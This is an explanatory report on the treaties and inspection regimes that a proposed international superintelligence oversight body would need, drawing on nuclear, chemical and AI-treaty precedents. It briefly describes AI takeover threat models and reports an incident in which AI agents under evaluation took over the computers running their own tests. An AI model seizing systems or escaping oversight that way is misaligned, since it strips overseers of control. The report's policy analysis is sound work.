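# International Agreements and Regulations Needed Alongside a Superintelligence Oversight Body

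## What a superintelligence oversight body is and why it needs treaties

A superintelligence oversight body is a proposed international institution that would supervise work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Its advocates often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made this comparison in September 2026, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because its host state has legally consented, but AI inspectors would have no such right anywhere until governments granted it, first in agreements with one another and then in domestic regulations.

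### What the body would oversee

Developers train a modern AI model with software that processes huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers improve. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid to train it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

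A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough gauge of capability, since more compute has tended to produce more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training runs on specialised AI chips. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip about 32 years and a thousand chips about twelve days. This is why many proposals for controlling AI focus on controlling chips, which are expensive physical objects that need housing and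 power.

Superintelligence is harder to define, and it has no agreed legal definition. The introduction to the MIRI draft uses the word in its ordinary sense, but the draft's formal definition of ASI covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft instead limits things inspectors can measure, such as training compute. News outlets and politicians also use the term loosely. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, uses "SI" to mean AI in general, and President Trump spoke of AI as "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could be read as covering every chatbot on the market or no AI at all.

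### What each form of body can do without a treaty

The body could begin as a private charitable foundation, as a UN agency, or as the technical office of a coalition of states.

A foundation is probably the quickest kind of oversight body to set up. It could publish safety standards, fund model evaluations, employ inspectors and name companies that refuse to cooperate. It could not enter a data centre without the owner's consent, because it would have no more legal right to be there than any other visitor. Some companies might agree by contract to let it in, but they could let the contract lapse, and the developer with the most to hide would be the least likely to sign.

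International status alone gives an oversight body limited power. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and a treaty behind its inspectors, but its authority covers only what that treaty covers. As Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations or disclose the results of its internal tests. A United Nations University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), recommended that any UN institution for AI concentrate on building norms and consensus, because the UN had little technical capacity to oversee the models. The UN has since gained an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which supplies evidence but has no inspectors. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September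 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

A coalition's technical office would work for governments that already have police, licensing powers and intelligence services. In the MIRI draft, this office is called the Coalition Technical Body, and it tracks chips and monitors training for a council whose first members are the United States and China. Without a treaty, such an office could still pool the information its members chose to share and test the models they chose to submit. But any member could expel the inspectors, and countries outside the coalition would have no obligations to it.

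### Five security concerns

Loss of control is the concern most specific to ASI. Training rewards a model for high scores, and nobody can read its goals off its weights, so a very capable system might pursue goals that its developers did not choose, and they might be unable to stop it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, explains in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) why he thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make an AI takeover about as likely as not. Part of his evidence is the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. His estimate is a judgement, and experts disagree widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely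 bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower.

People can misuse a capable AI model even if it is not superintelligent and stays under human control. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about AI-assisted biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). He asked for agreements banning this use of AI and for common standards for testing models. Sofi cites a March 2026 report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which warned that AI tools already let researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise. Cyber-attacks are the other standard example of misuse. Scher and colleagues expect attackers to be ahead for a period, though they accept that defenders may eventually harden critical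 systems against AI-enabled attacks.

A state that steals a frontier model's weights can get around a cap on training compute, even if everyone else complies, because it doesn't have to train the model itself. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US companies. This is a commentator's opinion rather than an investigator's finding, but it shows how little confidence some close observers have in the companies' security.

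States are also racing each other to build ASI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so neither side has much reason to stop first. A government that believed its rival was close to ASI might attack the rival's data centres before the work was finished. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treats this as a real prospect and presents verification and dispute settlement as the alternative to war. Under a weaker agreement, the United States and China would each declare their large training runs in advance. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* finds this plausible only while neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading government that did expect this would be worse off if it declared its runs.

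The last concern is espionage, which arises from the verification meant to address the others. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given assurance, but they would also have given opportunities to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks predicts the same problem with AI, where each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan.

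| Security concern | Kind of agreement meant to answer it | What the parties would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A ban, cap or licensing rule on development, with verification | To keep AI development within agreed limits and let others check |
| Cyber or biological misuse | A prohibition on weapons uses, with common testing standards | To outlaw such uses at home and test models before release |
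| Theft of models | Security standards for weights, with controls on transfers | To protect weights and stop the supply of chips to violators |
| A race that invites pre-emptive attack | Reciprocal limits or advance notice of large training runs, with a procedure for disputes | To declare major projects and answer questions before anyone acts |
| Espionage through inspections | Rules on access and confidentiality | To admit inspectors on fixed terms and protect what they learn |

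### Treaties, declarations and pledges

Governments and companies can make such promises in several ways, with very different legal effects. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after their parliaments or other authorities have approved it. A state that breaks a treaty wrongs the other parties, who may respond in ways that the treaty or general international law allows. A treaty does not normally bind companies directly. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the MIRI text, noted that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies build AI. A government that promises to limit AI training therefore needs a national law to make those companies comply.

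A political declaration creates no legal duty. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the text does not create an agency or set the thresholds at which one would act. Some understandings are even less formal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so a later government could not look up what its predecessor had accepted.

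Company pledges are voluntary too, and the company that makes one can usually rewrite it, but they have some value. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, and one company's pledge doesn't show what the others are doing. The White House accord on superintelligence, which leading US technology companies signed the same month, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators or set a deadline for reporting. Sofi doubts that such voluntary arrangements will survive competition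 between the companies, and the companies' incentives support his view.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed public text for a binding agreement is the November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's technical governance team. It was republished under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing. *Article III* of an earlier MIRI version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a secretariat. The 2025 draft instead puts an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge, because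 the MIRI team thinks any agreement's success depends on those two countries taking part.

The agreement aims to halt development of ASI until it can proceed safely, potentially for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have. Its fifteen articles fall into four groups. One sets up the council and its technical body. Another limits the scale of training and requires monitoring of AI chips. A third restricts research that would advance towards ASI or weaken verification, since developers could otherwise use better algorithms to get round the limit on computing. The fourth deals with countries that stay outside the agreement or break its rules, with sanctions first and force as a last resort.

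The draft puts all of this in one document, but its authors write that in practice different agreements would probably cover different parts. A footnote gives the example of nuclear agreements. One treaty established the IAEA, another dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons, and separate agreements covered US and Soviet arsenals. The authors call their numbers guesses and say that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will work. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the earlier version, they wrote that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Above all, they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

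### Designs that regulate, and governments that refuse

Other designs would let development continue under rules. OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, loosening the limits as safety techniques improve, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, favours a joint project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all domains. It models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that states created to run communications satellites. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the United States prepare verification technology and diplomacy now, though they are not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the downsides.

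Whether to halt advanced AI development or license it depends on how safe anyone can make the technology and how well they can predict its capabilities. Scher and colleagues say that no one, including regulators and standards bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values or can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. If they are right, a licensing office would have no proven alignment method to require of developers. OpenAI has more confidence in measurement, and suggests using perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But it admits that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and because it sells frontier models, it has an interest in rules that let it keep building them.

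Some governments reject international rules of either kind. In his General Assembly speech in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. At the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, and France called for an international one. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, noted that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly buy frontier AI and do not host the companies that make it. It added that many analysts expect little from any standards body that lacks the support of Washington and Beijing.

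## The nuclear model: a treaty, an inspectorate and separate safeguards agreements

The nuclear regime that Støre wants to copy is set out in several separate documents. The IAEA's statute, which took effect in 1957, made the agency responsible for promoting nuclear energy and checking that it is used peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970. Inspectors get their right to enter a particular plant from a third kind of document, the safeguards agreement that each state signs separately with the IAEA. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which widens that right.

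A state can accept some of these instruments and refuse others. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined the NPT, so inspectors there see only what those governments have agreed to put under safeguards. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the IAEA's safeguards results for 2025, reports that even within the NPT, three states without nuclear weapons still had no safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA could draw no conclusion about them. An AI oversight body could likewise have many members but no right to inspect some of them.

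The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors report suspected violations to a Board of Governors with 35 seats, 13 for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election. The Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which alone can order sanctions or military action.

### What the treaty requires

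The NPT divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them |
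| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and all exporters | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to such states only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | To respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and cooperate in its use |
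| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

Together these articles make up a bargain, in which most states give up the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament.

Two features of the NPT's text matter to anyone drafting an AI treaty. First, it never defines "nuclear weapon". The lack of a definition has been workable because everyone knew what a bomb was and because inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, not weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would have no such shared understanding to rely on. Second, Article III requires states to accept safeguards but doesn't describe the procedures, so the IAEA and its members have been able to improve inspections several times without amending the NPT. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

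Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections at home. Each has a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA inspect civilian facilities the government offers, and the government can withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore spends most of its inspection effort on countries without nuclear weapons.

### How a safeguards cycle works

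The cycle begins when the state declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the design of every facility that will handle it. Inspectors then visit to compare the building with the design. Under the original rule, a state could wait to submit the design until about six months before nuclear material arrived. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran refuses to apply the revised rule, although the IAEA regards it as a legal obligation.

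Next comes accounting. The operator keeps a ledger for each part of the plant and periodically, usually once a year, measures everything there. The difference between the ledger and the measurement is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a storage site starts the year with 100 fuel assemblies, receives 20 and ships 30, it should end with 90, and an inspector can count them. Plants that process uranium or plutonium as a powder or liquid are harder to check. Their material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

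Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal is evidence that someone opened a container, although the seal does not stop them from doing so. As long as the seals hold and the cameras run, inspectors do not need to measure the same material again. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in June 2026 that the first goal of a return to Iran would be to check whether the seals were still intact.

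During an inspection, officials compare the plant's ledger with the state's reports, count items and measure the radiation from a sample of them. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, because enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily) leaves microscopic particles that show how highly the operator enriched the uranium.

Finally, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state for the year. The better result, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The weaker one covers only the material the state declared. The latest count, in an EU (2026) statement to the Board, is 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 that have accepted the Additional Protocol but are still being evaluated. El Balad reports that 32 states without the Protocol received only the weaker conclusion. The IAEA drew no conclusion for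 another 11 because their agreements, written for countries with little or no nuclear material, were so outdated.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not show that nobody had taken enough for a bomb, so the IAEA also uses cameras and frequent visits.

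Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity. The traditional goal is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that would need further enrichment. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

This system costs little compared with spending on defence or AI. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts the operating part of the agency's regular budget at €436.1 million. Verification has usually taken somewhat more than a third of the regular budget, which would be about €160 million. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors, who carried out almost 3,000 verifications in the field at more than 1,400 sites in 2025. The funding is not secure, however. An EU statement on the agency's accounts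 puts unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT from the start and had a safeguards agreement. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had never had reason to enter. Safeguards at the time concentrated on declared material, and Iraq had not declared its enrichment work.

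The IAEA and its members responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples elsewhere to look for undeclared work. The Protocol still doesn't give them a right to go anywhere at any time, and the state may shield commercial secrets during a visit.

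The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The EU statement calls Protocols indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material. If that is right, an AI treaty that made the equivalent powers optional could repeat the mistake that Iraq exposed, and governments with something to hide would be the most likely to decline.

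### Iran

An exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the terms, as the IAEA verified in its reports, but complied less as American sanctions grew heavier.

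By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, against the 3.67% that the 2015 agreement allowed, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. This stockpile contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The step from 60% to the 90% usual for weapons is short. Inspectors had measured the stockpile and reported its growth, so governments knew what Iran was doing, but they disagreed about how to respond.

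On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. Nobody from the agency has seen the new plant since. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

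Diplomacy has not restored access. Grossi said that an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 required inspections, but Kelly also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister as saying there were no plans for them. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Western governments told the Board the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium for a year and a half.

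The Security Council has not solved the problem either. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board treated the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran as back in effect through a "snapback" procedure attached to the 2015 agreement, but Russia and China dispute that the procedure was valid. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), published in World Israel News, a strongly partisan outlet, reports that the Board referred Iran to the Council again in September 2026.

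The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but it left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was. An AI agreement that kept force as a last resort, as the MIRI draft does, would face a similar risk. An attack on a data centre might destroy many of its chips and leave the oversight body unable to locate the rest.

### States outside the treaty and the 2026 review

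The NPT has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy worried in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. The regime has done well by that measure, though American security guarantees also persuaded some allies that they did not need a bomb.

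Members normally hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), the United States and Iran clashed throughout, but the chair did not say who blocked consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

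Negotiators had already cut a great deal from the text to try to reach consensus. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists among the cuts a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for new US–Russian arms talks. The treaty and its safeguards agreements remain in force because neither depends on a successful conference. An AI treaty would also need to remain in force after a failed conference, especially if any review required unanimous agreement.

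### New START and its expiry

The NPT does not limit the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia, which hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, limited theirs through separate treaties. The last was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, to have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, and to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

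American and Russian officers inspected each other's sites without an international agency, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never properly resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both governments said they would keep to the limits. Wasil and colleagues observe that without inspections, neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

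New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep the central limits for a time, but the United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Russia and the United States, which have the two largest arsenals, are therefore under no treaty limit, and neither has a right to inspect the other's arsenal.

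### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Before Støre's proposal, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect the largest projects, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Wasil and colleagues consider verification a likely foundation for any AI agreement, though they do not propose copying the IAEA. They favour reserving some influence for the leading AI powers, much as the IAEA's Board reserves seats for advanced nuclear countries. They also favour sharing safe AI applications with members to encourage countries to join.

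The best argument for the nuclear analogy is that both technologies depend on physical inputs that are hard to make and come from few suppliers. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium powder, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An inspector could count them as easily as fuel assemblies if the owner had declared them all.

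In 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House took the opposite view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Some reasons to doubt the analogy are stronger than others.

Chips have far more civilian uses than fissile material. Ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so an inspector can learn a good deal about uranium's possible uses by measuring it. An AI chip looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to check what the chips had computed, and owners would worry that this could expose their trade secrets.

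A more basic difficulty is that models can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material leaves a shortage. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an auditor would find nothing missing. Nuclear safeguards could therefore guide the tracking of chips, but they would be little help in tracking finished models, which would need protection from theft in the first place.

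Thresholds for AI would be less stable than nuclear ones too. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A compute limit would therefore need regular revision. Detection would also have to be faster. A thousand H100s could start and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two monthly visits, so continuous monitoring would suit AI better than periodic visits.

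Private firms lead in AI, but this is a weaker objection to the nuclear model. Private companies own nuclear plants in several countries, and the IAEA applies safeguards to them through national law. However, governments built the first bombs and understood the technology before they regulated it, while today's AI companies know more about their systems than most governments do. An AI inspectorate would have to hire from the industry it inspected or pay to train its own specialists.

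Some opponents reject the institution itself, however well nuclear verification methods might suit AI. At the Security Council, Kratsios objected to any global regulator, so better seals or chip counts would not address his objection.

The hardest part of the nuclear model to adapt to AI is who must accept inspection. The NPT puts the heaviest obligations on countries without nuclear weapons and makes inspection voluntary for the five nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement would have to bind the leading AI powers, the United States and China, first. New START is a closer precedent because the United States and Russia opened their military bases to each other's inspectors, but it lasted only as long as their relations allowed. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal or inspections of it, but both China and the United States have accepted international inspectors under the Chemical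 Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member.

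## The chemical and biological models: one with inspectors, one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) each ban a whole class of weapon, and unlike the NPT, neither lets a few recognised powers keep theirs. The BWC took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The CWC took effect in 1997 and gave inspection powers to the OPCW. Comparing the two is about as close as arms control comes to an experiment on what inspectors add, though an imperfect one, because germs are also much harder to count than chemicals.

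### A ban defined by purpose

A treaty that only listed forbidden chemicals would be easy to evade, since a chemist could alter a nerve agent slightly and produce a molecule not on the list. A ban on all poisonous chemicals would be too broad. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

The CWC avoids both problems with a general-purpose criterion, which bans items according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, defence against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The limit on quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove. An army with ten tonnes of sarin cannot plausibly claim to be testing gas masks, as it could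 with a few grams.

The criterion applies even to chemicals that are not on the CWC's lists. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies everywhere use it, but Syrian forces still broke the treaty when they dropped it on towns. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when one of them killed Dawn Sturgess in England in 2018, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blames Russian operatives for that attack, though Russia denies involvement. Members later added Novichoks to the lists so that governments would have to declare them.

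The criterion works less well for tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. The OPCW's visits were meant to identify the chemical, not the culprit. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas, so the OPCW cannot check that they keep it for policing. The UK government accepts a Ukrainian investigation's finding that Russian forces are using such agents and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible independently.

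### Lists, declarations and routine inspections

The general-purpose criterion makes a chemical illegal, but it does not identify which of the world's chemical plants inspectors should visit. The CWC does this with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a further category for large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to routine inspection |
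|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little use except as weapons | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | More than 100 g | Any declared production |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas | More than 1 tonne for most | More than 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk for industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
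| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | More than 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | More than 200 tonnes |

Each government has a national authority that collects these figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW every year. The OPCW then chooses plants to visit, giving at least two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five for a plant in either of the last two categories. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that would bring industry inspections back to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants can be inspected, so each would be visited about once every 20 years on average, although the OPCW visits the riskiest plants more often.

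Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because they had helped to design them. Industry associations advised governments during the negotiations, and several countries held trial inspections at working plants. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to identify only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it does not reveal the rest of the company's recipe. The OPCW also restricts who may see the information members provide, and a Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes over leaks. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy head called this confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

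The OPCW does all this with about 500 staff and an annual budget of €83 million, roughly a fifth of the IAEA's operating budget. Its 193 members meet at a yearly conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and Wasil and colleagues note that some of these must go to the countries with the region's most advanced chemical industries.

The OPCW's funding is no more secure than the IAEA's. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a quarter of the 2026 budget was still missing in late November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), from the Russian state agency TASS, quotes the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that she had asked every division to pause its operational activities from December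 1.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, a weakness that Iraq exploited in nuclear safeguards. The CWC addresses this with challenge inspections, in which any member can request a short-notice visit to a suspected site anywhere on another member's territory, including a military base. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Otherwise, the accused country has no right to refuse the inspection.

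The country could still delay and limit the inspection. It must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so they might not get inside until about five days after the warning. They may watch the exits in the meantime. Once they are inside, the country can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms they see, an arrangement called managed access. A US law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security.

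No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the CWC took effect. A government that requested one would have to act on intelligence that it might prefer to keep secret. If the inspectors found nothing, that government would be embarrassed and might face a request in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure this.

The earlier MIRI treaty, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, would make challenge inspections harder to start than they are under the CWC, where a visit goes ahead unless the suspected country can get 31 votes to block it. The MIRI text would require a majority of a 15-member council to approve each inspection, after the council had tried for up to 24 hours to reach consensus. Since governments have been unwilling to use even the CWC's procedure, an AI treaty would probably do better to let the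 oversight body's own staff start some inspections, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### The destroyed stockpiles and Syria

A new member must submit its declarations within 30 days, according to the treaty summary on the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* page. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

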